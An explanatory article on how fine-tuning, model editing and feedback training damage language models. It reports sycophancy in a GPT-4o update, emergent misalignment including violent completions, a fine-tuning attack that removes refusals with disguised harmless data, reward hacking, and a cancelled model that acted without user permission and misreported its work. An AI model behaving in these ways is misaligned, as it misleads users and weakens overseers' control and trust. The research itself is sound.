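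Dense supervision of this kind can do harm even when the training answers are on-policy. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a worked solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With GRPO, it finished above its starting level in every category. With self-distillation, its mathematics score first rose from 33% to 56%, further than with GRPO, but was back at 34% by the end. Its tool-use score ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher changed quickly along with the student, scores fell to nearly zero during the sequence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student learns the teacher's mistakes and formatting habits, then passes them back to the teacher, which strengthens them.

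*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) provides another reason not to rely on a single measure of drift. Nie trained a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model on school mathematics with deliberately harsh SFT, then used the damaged model to teach a fresh copy of the original on text that the copy had written. The two models had moved almost equally far from the original (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the damaged model kept 83% of its score on two older tests and the copy kept 95%. Nie measured drift by comparing the words the models used, not by KL divergence, so this isn't a direct test of the relation that Shenfeld and colleagues found.

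SFT does not always cause forgetting. Nie's mild SFT run raised the mathematics score from 44.8% to 51.2% with no average loss on the older tests, while RL reached only 47.2%. Still, most studies that compared SFT and RL directly found more forgetting with SFT, and so did Luo and colleagues, even though they argue that RL is unsafe. The amount of forgetting under RL probably depends on how many tasks follow one another and how unfamiliar they are. *Retaining by Doing* supports the effect of unfamiliarity with a simulation in which RL also began to erase old behaviour once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did.

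### Choosing how to tune

The simplest precaution is to try several learning rates and use the lowest one that reaches the required accuracy on the new task. This may be enough for a single small update, but it doesn't protect a model through a long series of updates. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks, one after another, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Without replay, Qwen2.5 7B's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points between when it learned each task and the end of training.

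Replay adds old prompts to the SFT data for each new task. Ordinary replay reuses the original answers to those prompts. In on-policy replay, the latest checkpoint answers them again before each new task, and a scoring rule picks the best answers to include. With a replay budget of 1% of the new task's examples, the average loss was 4.3 points with ordinary replay and 2.3 with on-policy replay. With a 10% budget, on-policy replay reduced the loss to 0.65 points. The other two models showed similar improvements at the 1% budget.

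The scoring matters as much as the source of the answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary replay. They also found that selecting answers by the model's own confidence worked nearly as well as scoring them against the task's reference answers. Selecting by confidence requires no reference answers, but it creates the closed loop that degraded the coding models in Song and colleagues' experiment, and eight rounds may be too few for the damage to appear. A developer who has the original answers should keep them and use them to check the new ones.

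RL is a good choice when a program can check the answers and the model already gets some of them right. If the model never produces a correct answer, RL has nothing to reward, so a new fact or an unfamiliar format usually needs SFT or a document. As a middle option between RL and SFT, a developer can have the model write several answers to each training prompt, keep the correct ones for SFT, and repeat this before every pass through the data.

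LoRA doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. All of Nie's runs used it, including the harsh one in which the model lost a sixth of its score on the older tests. At Thomson Reuters, it reduced the damage but also reduced how much the model learned.

Protecting selected weights makes most sense when the developer can't keep any old data. Replay did much better than a penalty on changing such weights in Li and colleagues' monthly updates, and CPO's better results come from tests on one model family and one sequence of tasks.

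With any training method, a developer who has kept some old prompts can use them during training to compare the new model's output probabilities with the original's. The comparison doesn't require correct answers, and a sudden rise in divergence is a reason to stop and test. But a small divergence doesn't prove that the model is unharmed, so the old tasks still need scored tests before release.

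## Correcting single facts in the weights

Suppose a tax assistant's only error is quoting last year's tax-free allowance. Another round of fine-tuning would be a large change to correct one number. Model editing instead calculates a small change to the weights that alters the answer to one question and, ideally, nothing else. A single edit usually works. In sequential editing, a developer applies each new edit to the already edited model. After enough edits, the model may lose its general abilities as well as the edited facts, which researchers call editing collapse.

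### A layer as a store of keys and values

The most common editing methods, called locate-then-edit, find the part of the network that matters most for recalling a fact and change only that part. They usually choose a few feed-forward layers near the start of the network. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these methods treat such a layer as a memory. When the model reads "The president of the United States is", the layer turns the last token of the subject, "States", into a list of numbers called the key, *k*. A matrix of weights, *W*, then converts the key into another list, the value *v*, which steers later layers towards an answer. To change the answer, the method searches for a value that makes the new answer as probable as possible, then changes *W* so that the key produces that value.

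The change to the matrix, Δ, should also leave other facts alone. The editor therefore looks for the Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K* − *V*‖² + λ₂‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖²

*W*₀ is the original matrix. The columns of *K* and *V* are the keys and desired values of the new facts, and those of *K*₀ and *V*₀ are the keys and existing values of the knowledge to preserve. The double bars with a square mean the sum of the squares of all the entries, so each term measures an error. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each error counts. The best Δ has an exact formula:

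Δ = λ₁*RK*ᵀ(λ₁*KK*ᵀ + λ₂*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *R* = *V* − *W*₀*K* is the correction needed for the new keys, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse.

With a single weight, and with λ₁, λ₂, *K* and *K*₀ all equal to 1, an edit meant to raise the output by 2 raises it by 2/(1 + 1) = 1. It stops halfway because the old and new keys are the same, so raising the output for the new fact also raises it for the old one, which should stay unchanged. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 numbers, and the keys of different subjects mostly point in different directions, so an edit can come close to its target with little effect on other facts.

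ROME (2022) inserts one fact at a time and requires the new value to be exact, which corresponds to an infinitely large λ₁. MEMIT (2023) uses the compromise above to insert thousands of facts together, spreading the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) allows only changes that have almost no effect on the preserved keys, which corresponds to an infinitely large λ₂.

### Why edits that work alone fail in sequence

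When a developer runs MEMIT repeatedly, each calculation protects the original knowledge but not the facts that earlier edits inserted. A later edit can therefore overwrite an earlier one, and nothing limits the total change to the weights. AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits, which delays these problems but does not prevent them.

Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time, using CounterFact, a standard editing test that replaces true facts with false ones. The editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. The model stopped giving the new answers and lost much of its ability to tell positive sentences from negative ones, a simple test of general language skill. When the researchers inserted 10,000 facts in a single joint calculation, the model gave the new answers and kept its language skill. The model can therefore hold 10,000 new facts,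 and the damage comes from adding them one by one.

The example with a single weight shows how the changes build up. Suppose every edit asks for a correction of 1.

| Method | Total change after *t* edits | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore earlier edits | *t*/2 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Protect earlier keys | 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*t* + 1) | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Solve for all edits jointly | *t*/(*t* + 1) | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

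If each edit is computed independently, the total change to the weight grows linearly with the number of edits. Protecting earlier keys makes each new edit smaller than the last, and the total grows logarithmically. Solving for all the edits together never changes the weight by more than 1, however many edits there are.

For full matrices, Liu and colleagues prove upper limits on the growth of the weights that follow the same three patterns:

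ignoring earlier edits: *C*ᵣ*t* / (2√λₘᵢₙ)

protecting earlier keys: (*C*ᵣ*C*ₖ/α)(1 + ln *t*)

solving jointly: *C*ᵣ*C*ₖ/α

*C*ᵣ is the maximum size of a correction, and *C*ₖ is the maximum size of a key. λₘᵢₙ, the smallest eigenvalue of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, measures how strongly the preserved knowledge resists change in its least protected direction. α is a lower bound on how well the keys cover every direction.

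These limits are worst cases, since they allow for every edit needing a full-sized correction in the same direction. They describe the slow build-up better than the collapse, because logarithmic growth is too slow to explain a collapse by itself. Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits, 1 + ln *t* rises only from 8.6 to 10.2, yet in one test the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits even though MEMIT was protecting earlier keys. Liu and colleagues attribute this to corrections and keys getting larger as the weights grow, so that *C*ᵣ and *C*ₖ are no longer constant.

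### Making a sequence equal to a batch

A developer can get the joint solution from a sequence of edits by keeping two running totals:

*A* = λ₁Σ*kk*ᵀ + λ₂*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ

*B* = λ₁Σ*rk*ᵀ

where *r* is the correction for one fact and the sums run over all edits so far. The total change is then Δ = *BA*⁻¹. When a new fact arrives, this is the same as

new Δ = old Δ + λ₁(*r* − old Δ × *k*)*k*ᵀ*A*⁻¹

where *A* already includes the new key. The product of the old Δ and *k* is the effect that earlier edits already have on the new key. If they have moved the output by 0.9 of a required 1, the new edit has only 0.1 left to add. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, methods that only protect earlier keys leave out this subtraction. The batch-equivalent method also computes every key and correction from a saved copy of the original weights, so that these don't shift as edits accumulate.

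With this method, Qwen3 8B gave the new answer for 98.8% of CounterFact edits after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The size of one edited weight matrix grew by a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

Rounding errors matter over such long sequences. The fastest version of the calculation updates the previous result each time, and its success rate after 10,000 edits was 81.2%. Recomputing Δ from *A*, *B* and the original weights at every step gave the same 91.3% as a true batch. The two methods match exactly only if edits to one layer don't alter the keys that reach the next layer.

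Because *A* and *B* are sums, the formula also implies that a developer can withdraw a bad edit by subtracting its terms and recomputing Δ, provided they stored the edit's key and correction. Ordinary sequential edits can't be reversed this cleanly.

### What collapse does to a weight matrix

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the part of the matrix that repeated edits damage. Any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces:

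*W* = σ₁*q*₁*p*₁ᵀ + σ₂*q*₂*p*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction in the input, *p*, multiplies it by a strength, σ, and produces output in the direction *q*. In Llama 3 8B, a few of the strongest pieces account for much of the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt feed-forward matrices using only the strongest pieces, which together made up 5% of the total strength, and the model kept about 63% of its performance on language tests. Random changes to the strongest directions damaged the model severely, while changes of the same size to the weakest did almost no damage.

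They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits, 100 at a time. The strongest directions gradually turned until they were nearly at right angles to the originals, and the model's language abilities collapsed. The timing doesn't prove that the turning caused the collapse, because abilities fell quickly after about 1,000 edits, but the strongest pieces taken together changed sharply only after about 1,500.

Better evidence comes from REVIVE, a filter that protects these directions. It breaks each edit into pieces that link one input direction to one output direction, and deletes every piece that has a protected direction as its input or output. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, MEMIT's success rate was 0.08% without the filter and 83.45% with it. In GPT-J, an older model, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the size of one matrix from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to 163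 with it. Models edited through REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their language test performance, so they still lost some general ability.

REVIVE also far outperformed the unfiltered methods at 20,000 edits, but these edits came in groups of 100, so the weights changed only 200 times. Differences in group size make such figures hard to compare across studies. AlphaEdit lasted for about 8,000 edits when Zhang and colleagues applied 100 at a time, and for about 2,000 when Liu and colleagues applied them one at a time.

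### Methods that learn how to edit

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies lifelong normalization, a step shared by several editors that keep working over many edits. For each edit, the editor calculates a gradient that shows how the layer's output should change. It subtracts the average gradient of all edits so far and divides by their spread before calculating the change to the weights. Suppose each gradient has a shared part of 5 and an individual part of +1 or −1, which are added together. Without the subtraction, 100 edits would push the weights about 500 units in one direction. Subtracting the average removes the shared part, and the individual parts that remain largely cancel.

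The averages become more accurate as edits accumulate, so early edits can help later ones. Ma and colleagues found that edits in the second half of a sequence worked better when the model had already received those in the first half. Their method, StableEdit, therefore makes some practice edits first. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to Mistral 7B in groups of 100, StableEdit scored 87% on the edited facts, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit both scored zero. On another dataset, it scored 72% with Llama 3 8B after 500,000 edits.

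*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changes different layers for different facts. One small network picks half of the candidate layers for each fact, and another calculates the changes. After 8,000 single edits to Llama 3 8B, HiEdit scored 82% on the edited ZsRE facts and 48% on unrelated questions. Picking the same number of layers at random gave 80–81% on the edited facts but only 30–34% on the unrelated questions, so choosing the right layers mainly protects other knowledge. HiEdit also remained effective after 20,000 edits, though only in a test on one model and one dataset.

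### What the editing tests leave out

Most editing studies check whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to rewordings, and whether its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Many add a few general language tests. Scores depend heavily on how the answers are marked. The usual CounterFact scoring cuts the old and new answers to the same length, which can ignore part of a long answer. After 8,000 single edits, AlphaEdit scored 73% and HiEdit 67% by this method. When the HiEdit paper instead required the new answer to be the model's first choice, AlphaEdit scored 12% and HiEdit 32%.

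The batch-equivalent method also does less well under strict marking. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen3 8B gave the new answer to only 49% of reworded prompts and the expected answer to 8.8% of unrelated ones. The test itself partly explains the 8.8%, since an unedited Llama 3 8B scored only 22% on unrelated prompts under HiEdit's strict marking.

These standard checks don't show whether the model can reason with a new fact. An edited model might name a company's new chief executive but fail a question about where the company's chief executive was born. Ma and colleagues tested this after about 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B. With StableEdit, the model scored 79% on the edited facts and 37% on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Without normalization, the edits had almost no effect, and the model scored 39% and 30%. Editing therefore added about 40 percentage points to direct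 recall but only seven to reasoning.

An edited model may complete the sentence used for the edit correctly but fail when the same request is put as a question or an instruction. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that this often happened when they edited several facts about one subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. Changing the form of the prompt changes the key slightly, and the matrix that protects old knowledge magnifies this difference. In Qwen2.5 7B, the value moved by an average of 26.1 units, more than the 23.3 it could move before the answer became unreliable. When a value was edited for only one fact, it could move by 92.9 units before this happened.

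Replacing the protective matrix with a neutral one reduced the average shift to 17.4. The researchers argue that the protection is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects barely overlap. But their analysis used 200 samples, and small overlaps could still add up over thousands of edits.

### Twenty invented facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test of whether a model can use what it has learned. They taught Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts with ordinary fine-tuning rather than locate-then-edit. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained new LoRA matrices for each fact and merged them into the weights before starting the next.

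The study compared two kinds of training data. "Repeated statements" repeated the fact in the same two formats. "Varied examples" were 24 different texts: rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, statements of its consequences, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

The test questions were new to the model, and some required reasoning. One asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The answer is no, because the cold would melt it. Lenient marking also accepted answers that only stated the fact, which strict marking rejected. After the model had learned a single fact from repeated statements, its lenient score was 26–28 percentage points higher than its strict one. The gap was only 3–4 points when it had learned from varied examples. The model trained on repeated statements could recite the fact but often couldn't use it,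 and training it eight times longer brought no consistent improvement.

After correcting the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested the model on the first nineteen. They also tried self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acted as the teacher.

| How the model learned every fact | Strict accuracy on facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| SFT on repeated statements | 1% |
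| Distillation on the copy's answers | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| SFT on varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, training on repeated statements gave 2.9%, while training on varied examples gave 36.8%. On-policy training preserved more than training on the copy's answers, but supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen examples did better than both.

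O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a model stores a fact more firmly when it learns from varied examples. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of data separately for the first fact and the later ones.

| First fact | Ten later facts | Accuracy on the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Repeated | 9.0% |
| Varied | Repeated | 7.8% |
| Repeated | Varied | 47.8% |
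| Varied | Varied | 44.2% |

Training the model on varied examples of the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varying the examples of the first fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect an important correction just by training it well, because whether the model retains it depends on how carefully the team makes every later update.

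Many of the lost facts left traces. In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. Training on that fact had originally raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of that increase remained at the end. In these cases, 225 of the 327 wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The model often seemed to bring up a newer fact rather than to have lost the old one completely. This evidence is indirect, because a sentence can remain fairly probable even when the model can't recover the answer.

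Varied examples did not prevent wider damage. After twenty facts had been written into its weights, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions in mathematics, general knowledge and formatting fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt, the model correctly answered 77% of the questions that required using them, compared with about 46% from its weights alone. For a few new facts, supplying a document would have worked better and left the weights unchanged.

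Training on varied examples changed the weights less overall than training on repeated statements, which may partly explain its advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues had already linked forgetting to how far a model moves from its original behaviour. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model knew, so they may be harder to retain than ordinary corrections.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried to reduce interference by pushing successive LoRA updates into more separate directions. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with this method and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit. Ma and colleagues attribute part of lifelong normalization's success to separate directions, but the updates in O'Neill's experiment already overlapped very little, so separating them further could do little to help.

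### Errors that spread to other facts

Changing one fact can also break others that were correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this damage in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, using a network of 432,562 facts in which two facts are linked if they share a person, place or other entity. They used LoRA to teach models false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France. Then they repeated questions that the models had answered correctly about facts one to five links away from the changed fact.

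In one experiment with Qwen3.5 9B, the negative flip rate was 94% for facts one link away from an updated fact and still 75% at five links. This small decline suggests that much of the damage did not spread through the links. A separate test supports this. After 100 CounterFact updates, the same model lost 90% of its correct answers about entities that did not appear in the updates. The damage also varied widely between models and datasets. Gemma 4 31B lost only 9% of its correct answers after 100 updates from another collection.

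In all four models tested, nearby updates broke popular facts more often than obscure ones. A fact counted as popular if many other facts in the network had the same answer. Changing a popular fact also tended to break more of its neighbours, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5 9B. Confusion between similar names explained few of the errors, because pairs of entities with very similar names made up less than 1% of all pairs, although their flip rate was 64%.

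Zhang, Wang and colleagues then added a penalty to training that kept the model's answers to a small set of popular questions, unrelated to the facts being changed, close to the original ones. On Qwen3.5 9B, this reduced the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%. Using random questions reduced it to 74.7%, and using obscure ones reduced it to 71.6%. About two-thirds of the tested facts still flipped even with the popular questions, so a developer who edits a fact should also retest well-known facts, including some with no obvious connection to the edit, before releasing the model.

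## Correcting behaviour through feedback

Many complaints about an assistant concern its manner rather than factual errors. It may lecture people, refuse reasonable requests or agree with whatever they say. Developers cannot fix these problems by editing a single fact, so they collect ratings and better answers and train the model on those. This training often changes more of the model's behaviour than they intended.

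### How a new reward weakens the old ones

In RL, several signals usually judge each answer. One may measure whether it is correct, another whether it is safe, and a third whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. It doesn't give a formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

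total reward = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is a score, each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a user wrongly tells a tax assistant that they can deduct commuting costs. A frank answer corrects them. A flattering answer praises their planning and mentions the problem only vaguely. A quality signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A signal based on thumbs-up ratings and a signal for a warm tone both score the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

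The last column of the table shows how often the model would give the frank answer after training if it initially gave each answer half the time. These values come from the earlier formula for RL with a KL penalty, using β = 0.05.

| Signals and weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Frank share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 98% |
| Quality 0.8, thumbs-up 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 77% |
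| Quality 0.8, warm tone 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 77% |
| Quality 0.6, thumbs-up 0.2, warm tone 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 17% |

The frank answer still wins when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer wins when both are added, even though the quality signal scores the answers exactly as before. A developer who tested the two changes separately might therefore approve both. The share of frank answers would already have dropped from 98% to 77%, but only a test that measured frankness would show this.

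Keeping the quality weight at 1 and adding the other signals doesn't solve the problem, because only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. A signal's influence also depends on how far apart it places the answers. Thumbs-up ratings separate these two answers by 0.5, while quality separates them by only 0.2. If these are the only two signals, the ratings reverse the result once they make up more than 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, of the total weight.

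### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a failure of this kind. The company launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness by the following May. For each update, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model.

The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the model that combined them was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

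Before release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, including those that examined behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to test for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

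OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against its testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the test measured ratings that were also part of the new reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown a problem, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter statement, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

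In the longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so they don't establish how much the ratings contributed.

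OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results were good. It would give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and list known limitations in the notes for even small updates. The company later named reduced sycophancy as one of the significant advances in GPT-5.

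### How a small bias builds up

OpenAI's account gives no measurements of sycophancy in GPT-4o's earlier updates, so it can't show whether the model had been growing more agreeable for some time. The formula for penalised RL shows how that could happen. Suppose the flattering answer's total reward is only 0.01 higher than the frank one's. With β = 0.05, one round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by

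e^(0.01/0.05) ≈ 1.22

and raises its share from 50% to 55%. If the next round starts from the new model and penalises only movement away from that model, the odds rise by the same factor again. After ten rounds, the model gives the flattering answer 88% of the time.

Each version differs little from the one before it, so a developer can see the trend only by comparing each version with the first. A penalty tied to the original model would keep the share at 55% regardless of the number of rounds, but it would also limit changes that the developer wants. The calculation assumes that the bias stays the same and that each round runs until the model stops changing. In practice, developers adjust their signals between rounds, which may cancel a bias or replace it with another.

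### Losing refusals through harmless training

A model's behaviour can also get worse even when its training doesn't reward bad behaviour. Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that further fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken those refusals. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), later work found that how much they weaken also depends on which harmless examples the developer chooses.

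In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that refused nearly all harmful requests. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. The same amount of training reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. A developer who tested only the model's usefulness could easily miss the loss of refusals.

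The 85.7% is a worst case, and the effect varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite an earlier study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, across three models that process speech, fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

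Removing the fine-tuning examples whose gradients conflict with safety training isn't enough to protect a model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the examples that conflicted most, those that conflicted least, and a random selection, and all three did comparable damage. This suggests that the damage doesn't come only from a few unusual examples.

They propose instead that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they decoded the model's internal state after each layer to see which words it favoured. In the original model, refusal words overtook compliance words in the late layers. After fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength, but compliance words rose earlier and further.

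Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. For each of 100 harmful requests, they calculated *g*, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. They averaged the matrices *gg*ᵀ and took the largest eigenvalue, which gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. For one weight matrix in the final layer, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold after the harmless fine-tuning, while the equivalent figure for science answers rose only 1.2-fold.

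This rise may be a result of the damage rather than its cause. The gradient for a correct token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token, so it grows as the model becomes less likely to refuse, regardless of which part of the network is damaged.

The ease of repair is better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. Retraining on a few safety examples restored its refusals. Starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase could halve the success rate of harmful requests without changing the weights. A model that could no longer recognise a harmful request would probably need much more retraining.

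The practical remedy is for a developer to add some examples of correct refusals to every fine-tuning run, a form of replay, and to test refusals afterwards. LoRA and a training method that steers the weights away from sensitive regions also reduced the early damage, but both protected less as the fine-tuning data grew.

These precautions are meant to guard against accidents, but a customer who wants to remove a model's refusals can disguise the training data. *Safety Offset Learning* describes an attack that uses only harmless requests, paired with answers that first refuse and then comply. The attack gets past defences that act only on an answer's opening words, such as a fixed refusal phrase.

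### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the loss of refusals, which makes a model go along with harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment can give harmful answers to ordinary questions, so a test made up only of dangerous requests could miss the problem.

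The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues found about 20% misaligned answers on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They wrote a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences and had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10. To separate emergent misalignment from the general effects of fine-tuning, they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and compared the two. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

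GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs. Training on insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other, and lowered the 235-billion-weight Qwen3's score by 1.0 and 1.2 points. Across all the models, the effect tended to grow with size (correlation 0.67).

Some kinds of data can still misalign smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which medical data produced misalignment in about 42% of a 32-billion-weight Qwen3's answers, while insecure code had no such effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned on each dataset, including one whose pretraining data had made it better behaved beforehand.

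Training on feedback can carry this risk even when the data contains no malicious code. For example, a set of corrections could include bad financial advice that customers happened to like. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence that training on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, can have the same effect even when the training examples contain nothing harmful.

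### Remedies that hide the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one with no statistically significant misalignment. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by that checkpoint, and in five of those runs they had learned at least 90%. They couldn't choose among GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the original value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

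A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small change, and the same test was used to select the checkpoints and to evaluate them. On a harder test with adversarial prompts, the early DeepSeek checkpoint held up about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early Qwen checkpoint behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model. Stopping early seems to have prevented misalignment in the DeepSeek model but only hidden it in the Qwen model.

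Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to show it only when asked. It reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but suitable prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects other limits of such methods. In settings without emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting made two of six models more willing to obey explicit requests for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Three remedies used in production lowered the rate of misalignment, but particular triggers, including some harmless prompts, still produced it.

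Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the explanations are hard to compare because each rests on different models and data. The kind of harm also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things. Until the cause is clearer, a developer has to test several kinds of behaviour after each round of training, including some unrelated to the training data. Comparing the model with a copy trained on similar but harmless examples can show which changes come from the suspect data.

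### Trade-offs in OpenAI's latest models

When a model works as an agent, for example by editing files or using online services, its developer also has to correct how it uses its permissions. In 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was less likely to leave a task unfinished, but more likely to carry on without asking the user for permission and less reliable in describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it was hard to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

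In 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o despite signs of a behaviour problem. This time it blocked the release, as it had promised. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and use RL to reward the correct behaviour. A reward for staying within scope would compete with any reward for finishing the task, as quality competes with approval in the tax example. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one way to catch such conflicts early: the company counts warnings of misaligned behaviour throughout RL and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

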